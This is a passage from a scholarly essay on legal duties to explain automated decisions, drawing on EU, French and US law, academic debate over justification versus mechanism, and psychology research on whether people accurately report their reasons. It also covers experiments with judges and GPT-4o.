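It is uncertain whether Article 86 applies yet. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for this right and for most of the duties on high-risk systems. An amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, kept that general date in *Article 113*. But for the listed uses, it postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set out the main duties for them until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide that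 lists eleven changes made by the regulation, does not mention it.

On a literal reading, then, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the provision that makes a system high-risk does not yet apply. An organisation could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can invoke Article 86 before then. The reason for the delay supports the opposite conclusion. According to the same guide, legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and certification bodies were not ready, and a municipality can tell a parent what part a language model played in a refusal without either. A court will probably have to decide whether the right already applies.

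### French limits on systems that rewrite their own rules

French law goes further towards requiring an explanation of how the program works. Under the French code on relations between the public and the administration, a person subject to a decision based on an algorithm can ask how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to it. The authority must also disclose the data processed and their sources, the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting as applied to that person, and the operations the software carried out. If a program calculates a housing allowance from income, rent and family size, an official can meet these requirements because someone wrote down each step.

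In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes against the constitution, upheld a law that allowed public bodies to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators had challenged the law, and the Council upheld it partly because of its safeguards. The public body must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, if they appeal, must reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing certain protected secrets, it may not base a decision on the algorithm alone. EU law instead has a court or authority balance the interests in that situation.

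The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it handled their case. It concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This ban may not exclude language models. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it does not revise anything while processing the parent's file, and an authority could test and approve each new version before using it. The ban more clearly targets systems that keep learning from the cases they decide. However, the Council's reason for the ban is broader. If an authority must be able to explain in detail how the software handled a case, approving a version whose computation nobody can describe may not be enough. On a strict reading,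 an authority would need something like mechanistic interpretability before it could let a language model refuse benefits on its own, though on a looser reading the data, the model's instructions and the results of counterfactual tests might be enough.

French law doesn't hold officials to the same standard. A caseworker changes her rules of thumb as she sees more files, and no superior has to approve each change before she decides the next case. But the Council's restriction applies only to decisions based exclusively on an algorithm, so an authority can avoid it by having an official genuinely review each case.

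### The factors a lender actually considered

American credit law applies the same standard to decisions by people and machines. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. A lender may not merely write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored".

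If the lender uses a scoring system, it must name to the applicant every factor that was a principal reason for the decision, and it may name only factors that the system scored. If a loan officer decides by judgement, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed.

The duty is otherwise modest. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, and the notice need not say that the residence was too short. The commentary also says that a lender whose system scores the age of an applicant's car must disclose that factor, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Such a notice explains the decision faithfully but does little to justify it.

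Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which factors to call principal. The commentary accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. The two can give different answers, as a hypothetical applicant shows:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
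|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 18 | 30 | 12 | 38 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Use of existing credit | 12 | 15 | 3 | 28 | 16 |

Both methods rank payment history first. If the lender gives two reasons, the first method adds length of residence and the second adds use of existing credit. Both notices would name factors that the system scored, but they would suggest that the applicant improve different things. So even with a fully transparent system that has three factors, the lender has some choice about which reasons to call the main ones. With a neural network, the lender first has to estimate how much each factor contributed, which is a second source of disagreement.

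The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot excuse a vague or inaccurate notice by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. A later administration can easily withdraw such guidance, but the agency cannot repeal the duty to give specific reasons, because that duty is in the Act itself. In November 2025 the agency proposed narrowing Regulation B, including its rules on the discriminatory effects of neutral lending policies, but it did not propose changing the content of refusal notices.

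According to the first line of the argument from human decision-makers, a duty to give reasons and a right to an explanation require the same thing: the facts, the rule, and how the rule applies to the facts. That describes the Danish parent's letter and perhaps Article 86. It does not describe a credit refusal, where there is often no legal rule to apply, because a private lender may generally turn down a customer on any ground the law does not forbid. The applicant cannot check the notice against a statute, and its value depends on whether it lists the factors that led to the refusal. A loan officer who refuses someone out of irritation and writes "insufficient income" breaks Regulation B even if the income was insufficient. So does a lender that lets a language model decide and then uses a second program to pick the most plausible reasons from the file, unless those are the factors the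 language model used.

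## Does the law need a justification and not a mechanism?

Credit and data protection laws often require an organisation to disclose the factors that actually produced a decision. The lawyers who have developed the argument from human decision-makers in most detail start instead from the older duty to give reasons. They think this duty already sets the right standard for machines, and that describing how a model works would not help an authority meet it.

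### From the caseworker's brain to the model's weights

In *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), a post on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, Jacob Livingston Slosser, Henrik Palmer Olsen and Thomas Hildebrandt make the argument about routine casework like the parent's application. They say the purpose of giving reasons is to let the person affected challenge the decision, appeal or apply again, so she needs to know its legal basis. If the parent learns that the municipality compared the diagnosis with a list and did not find it, her lawyer can attack the list, the comparison or the diagnosis.

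Their next premise is that nobody who appeals against a caseworker's refusal currently receives an account of how her brain is built, which of her thoughts mattered most or how she tried to overcome her biases. They also argue that people and software do similar work. A caseworker learns from past files, gathers the applicant's details and asks whether the new case looks more like past approvals or past refusals. Software is good at this kind of sorting. They conclude that machines should meet the human standard of giving reasons, "no more, no less".

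The three support the premise about practice by remarking that authorities very rarely set out how much weight each criterion carried. That is a fair description of caseworkers, but lawmakers and courts already require more of some software. French authorities must disclose how an algorithm weighted its parameters, and SCHUFA must explain its weighting when a score was decisive. The human standard is therefore a proposal for what the law should be, and it describes current law only in some fields.

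The Verfassungsblog post also limits its claim to decisions based on written files and earlier cases, and is less certain about harder ones. It concedes that adopting today's standard could entrench that standard. It describes a typical refusal as standard text that states the rule, says the applicant's information did not fit the criteria and explains how to complain. An authority that already sends such letters could let software write them and truthfully claim that its explanations had not got worse.

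### A cause is neither a good nor a bad reason

In *Explanation and justification*, an essay on a Canadian privacy bill that later lapsed, Hadfield imagines a loan officer who decides on an application while inside a brain scanner. The scan might accurately show that a certain region of his brain was instrumental in the refusal. The applicant would know a cause of the refusal, but nothing that counts for or against it. A lender may refuse her because it expects to lose money on the loan, but not because of her race, because she paid no bribe, because a random number generator passed her over, or because the officer used her application as a chip in a poker game and lost.

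Hadfield concludes that people affected by automated decisions need "justifiable AI", whose decisions someone can defend under the rules of the community. Explainable AI, as computer scientists use the term, mainly serves those who build or use a system. An explanation of how a system reached a decision could once also justify that decision. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections and could explain its advice, so a doctor could reject it if a crucial step seemed unjustified. People had written all of MYCIN's rules using medical expertise, so an account of how it reached its advice was also a medical argument for that advice. A neural network derives its rules from data, and a description of its computation does not justify the result.

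The examples of Hadfield's scan and the caseworker's neurons show that knowing the mechanism is not enough to tell whether a decision was right. It does not follow that knowing the mechanism is never necessary, which is the claim the argument from human decision-makers depends on. For example, a doctor's certificate does not by itself entitle the parent to compensation, because the illness must also be serious enough, but the municipality can still turn down an application without one.

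Hadfield writes that people do not want the causal details of a decision "except to the extent that causation is relevant to a rule" about how to make it. Causation is relevant to many such rules, and everything on her list of forbidden grounds concerns what made the loan officer refuse. An applicant whom a bank refused because of her race has a complaint even if no sensible bank would have lent to her. Anyone who wants to rule out such discrimination has to find out what the decision depended on.

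A counterfactual test may sometimes be enough to find out what caused a decision, without opening the model. Anyone who argues that the law never needs a mechanism must show both that stated legal grounds are enough in ordinary cases and that evidence from outside the model is enough whenever a rule makes the cause relevant. Defenders of this view have mostly argued for the first claim, and have proposed tests of whether a machine's stated grounds are good enough.

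### Judging the draft instead of the model

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine can think. A person exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the person cannot tell which is which. Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt adapt this into an "administrative Turing test", in which a caseworker and a program each draft a decision on the parent's application. Without knowing who wrote which, a senior official chooses the draft that decides the case more convincingly and explains it better. She finalises and signs it, and the result joins the program's training data.

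Under this design, an official has to choose between two drafts, whereas she could approve a single machine draft without much thought. If the two drafts disagree, she can also see that the case is not clear. New human drafts also stop the program from repeating old practice indefinitely. If doctors start to diagnose a condition differently, a caseworker may take account of the change before any past decision reflects it. But the municipality still has to pay a caseworker to draft every decision it tests, so it would save work only by testing a sample.

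Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would eventually let a program decide cases by itself, though he accepts that American constitutions would need amending first. He proposes a test named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, then assesses the opinions without knowing which ones came from the program. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's, Volokh considers it good enough to do the job, provided that its operators can protect it from hackers.

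He also describes how such a program could reach its decisions. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each opinion was, and adopt the result whose opinion scored highest. In the parent's case, it would write the best refusal and the best award it could, then issue the one it rated more persuasive. Volokh prefers to judge opinions by persuasiveness rather than correctness because lawyers often disagree about what is correct, whereas each evaluator can report whether an opinion convinced her that the result was right.

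Volokh does not expect the opinion to reveal how the program reached its result, because the program's task is "not to write a true account of why the result was reached". He thinks that human judges often cannot give such an account either. He also does not require the program to follow rules in any familiar sense. He imagines one artificial judge, Hal, that applies programmed legal rules, and another, Robby, that might generate millions of opinions and screen them against the binding precedents. Volokh prefers Robby if the panel finds its opinions more consistent with the law.

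In the administrative test, an official reads every decision before it goes out. Volokh's panel assesses the program in advance, and the program then works unsupervised, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's drafts after making the associate a partner. Neither procedure tests whether the stated reasons influenced the result, because a reader who compares finished texts can only tell which reasons are better.

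### The considerations someone acted on

Sarid and Ben-Zvi agree that causes do not justify a decision, but they think administrative law requires the official's motivating reasons as well as a good legal argument. In their view, giving these reasons is part of treating the person affected as a rational being, because it tells her why the state used its power against her in particular.

They imagine an administrator who refuses someone a benefit. When the claimant asks why, the administrator explains only who appointed her, under which laws, and how carefully she avoids bias. All this may be true and reassuring, but the claimant still does not know why she was refused. A municipality gives the same kind of answer if it tells the parent only how engineers trained its software, or that the software passed Volokh's test.

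The municipality might reply that the software's good record is itself a reason to follow it. Philosophers call this a second-order reason, meaning a reason to act on other reasons or set them aside. It does not bear directly on the child's illness. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that second-order reasons are sometimes enough, for example when the evidence favours none of an agency's options and it has to pick one. They think opaque software is different, because the authority acts on a prediction supposedly supported by something in the data but cannot tell the person what that is.

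Sarid and Ben-Zvi finally argue that people can usually report their motivating reasons, while opaque algorithms cannot. They admit that officials sometimes give false reasons, knowingly or not, but argue that occasional mistakes do not make human reasoning opaque, any more than a misunderstanding between friends makes conversation impossible to follow. Lawyers can criticise an official's account because she thinks in much the same way as they do, and courts can look behind it if there is strong evidence of bad faith. This argument assumes that people describe their own reasons fairly accurately, and Sarid and Ben-Zvi base that assumption on everyday experience. They do not call for a ban on opaque software, because they think greater speed or accuracy may outweigh the lack of reasons.

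Their account of the case law is too simple. They cite the census case to show that the US Supreme Court looks at motivating reasons rather than justifying ones. The Court looked at both. It first held that asking about citizenship was a reasonable choice given the evidence, and then rejected the stated reason for asking as contrived.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi's definition of an inscrutable algorithm raises a more serious difficulty. They call an algorithm inscrutable if nobody can independently verify its predictions when they receive them. They exempt face recognition because a person can compare the photographs without knowing how the software matched them. That standard also exempts much of the parent's case, since an official can read the file and the statute and judge whether the illness is serious. Her check would establish whether the refusal is justified, but not what led the software to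 it. If such a check is enough for face recognition, they need to explain why it is not enough for the letter. Their objection is much stronger against a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when the judge has to decide on bail.

### Whose reasons does the law want?

Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, deny that reasons have to come from someone's motives. Software without motives can still produce reasons that justify a decision. They hold that if it does this as well as a person, nothing else about those reasons matters. Even a human official's motives may have little to do with the legal justification for her decision.

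They add that administrative law exists to justify decisions and not to explain the people who make them. If a court asks the caseworker to say more about her refusal, she has to reconstruct the municipality's reasons and leave out her own feelings about the family, since the only motivation that could matter is the institution's.

Slosser and Olsen's reply partly misreads Sarid and Ben-Zvi. Slosser and Olsen take them to believe that justifying reasons can come only from motivations, but Sarid and Ben-Zvi's example of the lactose-intolerant woman, who had a motivating reason and no justifying one, depends on distinguishing the two. The actual disagreement is about which kind of reason the law requires. Their views on institutions are closer than they appear, because Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that a body with many decision-makers can have motivating reasons of its own.

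Danish law is a good test of the reply because it requires reasons to be truthful. If the caseworker refuses out of irritation but correctly cites the diagnosis, Slosser and Olsen can treat her irritation as a private matter and her letter as truthful, as long as the municipality really does refuse applications based on such illnesses. This is defensible where the statute leaves no choice, because an appeal body that agrees the illness fails the legal test would refuse the application whatever the caseworker felt.

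The same answer is less convincing where the law leaves the authority a choice. Several results may then be lawful, with good reasons for each, so a sound argument for one does not explain why the applicant did not get another. She needs to know what decided the outcome, and the Danish Act requires the authority to tell her.

Institutions can also hide their motives. If the department is short of money and its head tells staff to refuse a third of all applications, citing the diagnosis each time, the municipality would be misstating its reason in the letters. An investigator would look for the real reason in budget papers and instructions rather than in one caseworker's mood, but she would still be asking what caused the refusals.

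A language model makes this harder to trace. Some of the municipality's policy may be in the written instructions it gives the model, which an investigator can read. The rest may come from the past decisions it used to train the model. If those decisions date from the years of the quota, the model may keep refusing at the old rate long after everyone has forgotten the memo, and cite the diagnosis in every letter.

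Slosser and Olsen might reply that the grounds in a letter become the municipality's reasons when an official signs it. The law accepts something similar. Re (2024) points out in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that clerks draft most American judicial opinions and the judges adopt the reasoning afterwards. But adopting reasons normally involves considering them. If signing an unread letter were enough, no signed letter could misstate an authority's grounds, so the rule that reasons must be truthful would have no effect.

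The institutional answer therefore works when an official reads the parent's file and finds the model's grounds convincing. It fails when a municipality signs whatever the model produces, because nobody there has weighed anything and the letter's truthfulness depends on what happened in the model.

### How much does persuasion prove?

Even the careful official has to be convinced for good reasons, but the proposed tests measure only whether she is convinced. Re distinguishes rhetoric, which aims to persuade, from reasoning, which shows what the facts support. The two often go together, but effective rhetoric can mislead readers about what caused a result and whether it is justified.

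He also describes how judges sometimes change their minds because a planned opinion "will not write", meaning that the argument fails when they try to put it on paper. Software that can produce a plausible opinion for almost any conclusion weakens this safeguard. A caseworker who has to explain in her own words why weekly seizures are not serious may realise that they are, but she may not realise it if a model has already written the explanation.

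The same fluency creates a problem for Volokh's way of choosing results. Invented numbers show how it could go wrong:

| Opinion in the parent's case | Evaluators convinced, plain version | Evaluators convinced, most persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the compensation | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Refuse it | 45 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Each opinion goes to the evaluators separately, so the figures need not add up to 100. The plain versions favour paying. But perhaps a long series of medical distinctions lends itself to impressive prose, so the refusal gains more from good writing. The program compares only the most persuasive versions, so it refuses. If it wrote so well that the two opinions convinced 97 and 98 evaluators, a single evaluator would decide the parent's case.

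Re thinks readers may eventually face two equally plausible opinions in almost every contested case. They would then stop reading the opinions and judge decisions by who made them and who approves of them. He also considers a happier outcome, in which excellent arguments on both sides make the better one easier to recognise, and suggests courts could have software write a dissent to every decision. An official choosing between two drafts gets some of this benefit, but only if the drafts reach different results.

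Greater persuasive skill can have a large effect even against expert competition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Conversations with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points further towards the position than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours on research.

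The researchers fixed the position before each conversation, so the change in people's ratings measures how well the persuader argued. The change would have been just as large if the position had been mistaken but equally easy to defend. Likewise, a program that has to defend a refusal starts from a fixed position, and its success in persuading people doesn't show that the refusal was correct.

In the first experiment, the AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. In a second, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the unrestricted version. The researchers conclude that the AI systems' advantage came from supplying more information faster. If this carries over to written decisions, a senior official may prefer the machine's draft because it contains more information,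 and may also recognise it by its length. A municipality that runs the administrative Turing test should therefore require both drafts to be the same length.

These participants were members of the public discussing policy, whereas Volokh wants evaluators with decades of practice at resisting advocates. Knowledge helped somewhat, as the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A senior official can also check each claim against the file, which makes her harder to mislead about the diagnosis than about a general question such as whether an illness of this kind is "serious". Her approval is good evidence that a draft is sound to the extent that she checks its claims, and much weaker evidence if she only finds it convincing.

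One judge's use of ChatGPT shows the difference. Re recounts that Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal asked it to summarise an area of law and put its paragraph into a judgment. He already knew the answer, so he could tell whether the summary was correct without relying on how well it read.

For fact-finding, Volokh would test a program's accuracy rather than its persuasiveness. He would give it recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers already know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence emerged later, and see whether it gets the facts right as often as human judges do. An authority could adapt this test for routine decisions by mixing in files on which experienced lawyers had agreed the correct result in advance, and recording how often the senior official chose a persuasive draft that was wrong.

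To test for prejudice, Volokh proposes giving the program pairs of cases that differ only in a witness's race or sex, and making it forget the first case before it decides the second. This counterfactual test reveals a dependence on race or sex that a panel reading finished opinions could miss. If the results differ, the evaluators ask the program to explain the difference, and its designers correct it if the explanation does not persuade the evaluators. That last step makes the test depend on persuasion again, and a sufficiently fluent program might persuade the evaluators to dismiss real bias. They would do better to require a reason that they can check against the law and the two case files.

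By proposing this test, Volokh in effect accepts that a good justification is sometimes not enough and that someone has to find out what the result depended on. This doesn't require mechanistic interpretability as long as the testers think to change the right fact. A test that varies only race and sex would not detect a model that refuses parents for spelling mistakes in their letters.

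## How well do people's stated reasons match what moved them?

Sarid and Ben-Zvi's objection to opaque software depends on the assumption that people can usually report their motivating reasons. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1970s, mostly with a version of the counterfactual test. Researchers change one feature of a situation for only some participants, compare the two groups' decisions, and ask people why they made them. If the feature changed the decisions but hardly anyone mentions it, some of the stated reasons left out something that influenced the decision.

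### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their own judgements. On their account, someone explaining a choice looks for a plausible cause and reports that.

In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had played any part. In a similar test, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favored the right-hand side.

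In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. These explanations may have been partly right, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that the cue may have worked only alongside other causes. But a shopper who chose one of four identical pairs of stockings and credited its knit could not have been even partly right, because all four had the same knit.

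Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The error rates in these experiments therefore do not measure how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life.

In another study, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows found both accurate and inaccurate reports within a single task. Women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials, was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her and then reported how each fact had influenced their ratings. For ratings of her intelligence, these reports correlated at 0.94 with the facts' real effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation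 was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for her sympathy and 0.11 for her flexibility.

Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings and did about as well as the participants, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on common beliefs about what makes a person seem intelligent or likeable, and that the participants had not observed their own thinking.

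It may not matter to the parent how the caseworker knows her reasons. If she correctly writes that the diagnosis decided the case, the parent can use that information even if the caseworker inferred it from her training. But such inferences fail when an official departs from her training, and those are often the cases in which a challenger most needs to know the real reasons.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the stocking study, objects that the study tests whether people know what caused their decision, whereas introspection concerns the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the stockings and settled on one. This is a fair defence of introspection but a limited one of stated reasons, since a court investigating discrimination wants to know whether a factor such as race caused the decision, even if the official can accurately describe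 how she went through the file.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Group comparisons cannot show which individuals gave a wrong explanation. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

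In 354 such swaps, participants objected at the time in only 46, or 13%. Including suspicions they voiced afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of genuine choices. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

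Researchers have since reproduced the effect with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. But most of this work assumes that people who don't report a swap failed to notice it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice a swap but say nothing. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and the computer swapped 8 of 30 choices. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, the share rose to 92.1%. Participants' pupils also widened at swapped pictures they had not reported, which suggests that they had noticed something at the time.

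Ten of the 41 participants never objected during the experiment, yet they later identified most of the swaps. Nine of the ten had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen. These people knew their own preferences, but they went along with the situation and gave false reasons.

The correction is weaker for faces, which the original study used. In a second experiment, the 23 participants failed to report about a quarter of the swapped faces, either at the time or later. They also had more swaps to notice than the participants in 2005, and no skilled card trick to mislead them. Choice blindness therefore seems real for some quick choices between similar things, but 13% probably far underestimates how often people notice a swap.

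### What people report accurately

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately what influenced a decision when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause, and when there are few other plausible causes. They thought that asking immediately helps, because people later forget what was present when they decided and fill the gap with a stock explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson found some evidence that professionals can report their reasons accurately. Researchers had compared the weight that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said they gave various indicators with the weight inferred from their judgements. The two differed considerably, but there was some agreement in almost every study. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this agreement to training, since a clinician learns which test scores indicate severe illness and can recite the rule. A caseworker who applies the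 municipality's list of serious conditions every week is in a similar position.

Recent work gives a more favourable picture. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then stated how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers calculated from the choices how much it actually had. On average, the stated and calculated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. About half of those choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded.

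The researchers also paid other people to study a participant's choices and work out the weights. These observers did worse than the participants themselves, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This counts against the view that people know their own reasons only as an outsider would. The results also surprised 147 decision scientists, who had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes. Earlier studies of such weights typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools.

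The conditions favoured accuracy because every attribute was on the screen and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. They did not test whether participants noticed an influence like the position of the stockings. Accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate. So a caseworker's confidence that she knows why she refused an application is weak evidence that she does.

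### Two generals before the same judges

Judges differ from shoppers in training and experience, and they have to write down their reasons. The experiment most directly relevant to judicial reasons is reported in Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016). Thirty-two US federal judges spent 55 minutes on an appeal from the international tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. They read the briefs, decided whether to uphold the conviction, and wrote a short summary of their reasons.

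The defendant, the head of a neighbouring country's army, had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The appeal depended on whether the law requires such help to be "specifically directed" at a crime. The prosecution conceded that his help was not, so he had to go free if the requirement existed.

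One of the two things Spamann and Klöhn varied was the precedent each judge received. Some judges received *Vasiljević*, an earlier decision that mentioned specific direction as part of aiding and abetting. The others received *Šainović*, which rejected that requirement. Neither precedent was strong, because a lawyer could plausibly argue that it did not settle the case.

The researchers also varied the defendant. Some judges were given the case of Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others were given that of Borislav Vuković, a Serb who told the trial court that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died". These differences have no bearing on whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction. Law professors surveyed by the researchers expected the precedent to matter more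 than the defendant.

The precedent had no detectable effect, although with 32 judges a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. But the share of judges who upheld the conviction was 45 percentage points higher for Vuković than for Horvat. The judges' summaries, which the study's *Online Appendix* reproduces word for word, show that 7 of the 17 judges in Horvat's case upheld his conviction, so the gap implies that about 13 of the 15 judges in Vuković's case upheld his.

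The written reasons concern the law. One judge overturned Horvat's conviction because, without a requirement of specific direction, waging war would itself become a crime. Another upheld Vuković's because the requirement would make helping with a crime almost the same as committing it. Either judge could have used either argument for either man. Nine judges who had *Vasiljević* mentioned it, and seven of them declined to follow it, mostly because they agreed with the prosecution that the remark in the case was incidental or taken out of context.

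According to Spamann and Klöhn, the judges' written reasons do not mention the defendant's characteristics at all, but the appendix contains a small exception. A judge who upheld Horvat's conviction wrote that Horvat had not disciplined officers or suspended support while the killings were going on, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". This judge rejected the remorse as an excuse, and no judge wrote that it counted in Horvat's favour.

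The judges may have understood their own thinking despite this silence. *Heart Versus Head* (2015) points out that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the parties. A judge who realised that she disliked Vuković would therefore have been very unlikely to write it down. The experiment cannot separate a lack of candour from a lack of self-knowledge, and someone challenging a decision in a real case faces the same difficulty.

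The experiment also doesn't show that all the written reasons were false. If Vuković's character never made a judge more lenient, the 45-point gap means the choice of defendant decided the votes of roughly 45 judges in 100. The other 55 would have voted the same way for either man, and the experiment gives no grounds for doubting their reasons. With so few judges, the true share whose votes depended on the defendant could be much smaller or larger, and no one can tell which judges they were.

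Even a judge whose vote depended on who the defendant was may have described her motivating reasons correctly. Perhaps her dislike of Vuković made the prosecution's legal argument look stronger, and she then decided on the basis of that argument. Her summary would be sincere and name a consideration she acted on, but leave out why it convinced her. That omission may not matter to an appeal court reviewing only whether the argument is sound, but it matters a great deal to Vuković if the same argument would not have persuaded the judge to convict Horvat.

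The experiment has other weaknesses. The appendix marks at least three decisions that judges apparently entered by mistake, since their reasons support the opposite result. Two judges in Horvat's case gave no real judgment, one for lack of time, but count as not upholding the conviction. Correcting the three entries and leaving out these two judges would reduce the gap to about 33 points, which chance could more easily produce in such a small group. The two versions also differed in several ways, so the result may reflect nationality, remorse, later career or a combination. One judge who upheld Horvat's conviction wrote that the outcome could have been completely different with the usual time for review.

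A later experiment also found no evidence that sympathy influenced judges' decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident, and registered their plan in advance. Judges may have feelings about a defendant who gloats over the dead that they don't have about an ordinary motorist.

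### The same appeal, with students and a language model

The follow-up study *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite American law schools. The students' decisions followed the precedent rather than their sympathies, the reverse of the judges' pattern, so a student who cited the precedent was naming something that affected the group's decisions. The task alone therefore does not explain the gap between the judges' stated reasons and what moved them, and legal experience did not close that gap.

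In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. Like the students, it responded strongly to the precedent but not to the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant. They tried various instructions to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist judge, meaning one that decides by legal rules alone.

If GPT-4o wrote an opinion in this appeal that relied on the precedent, it would cite a factor that influenced its decisions. The experiment does not show the same for the federal judges. But Posner and Saran tested what changed the model's decisions, and separate tests are needed to establish whether its explanations are faithful. Newer models may also respond differently to the same case.

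### Anchors and parole hearings

Judges can also be swayed by things that have nothing to do with the people in front of them. One example is anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts towards a number they have just seen. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges with hypothetical cases. In one, a truck had badly injured the plaintiff, and the judges had to say how much compensation they would award. Some first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The injuries were so serious that the motion had almost no merit, but the judges who had ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the others.

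These judges only had to name a sum, so the experiment shows that they were influenced but not whether they would have admitted it. In a study Nisbett and Wilson describe, sixty students estimated how people had behaved on average in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one particular person had behaved. This anchor had a huge effect on some estimates and none on others, but when asked, the students reported relying on it moderately every time. If judges are no better at recognizing what influenced them, an opinion that carefully lists the plaintiff's injuries may explain why the award is large, but not why it is $882,000 rather than $1,249,000.

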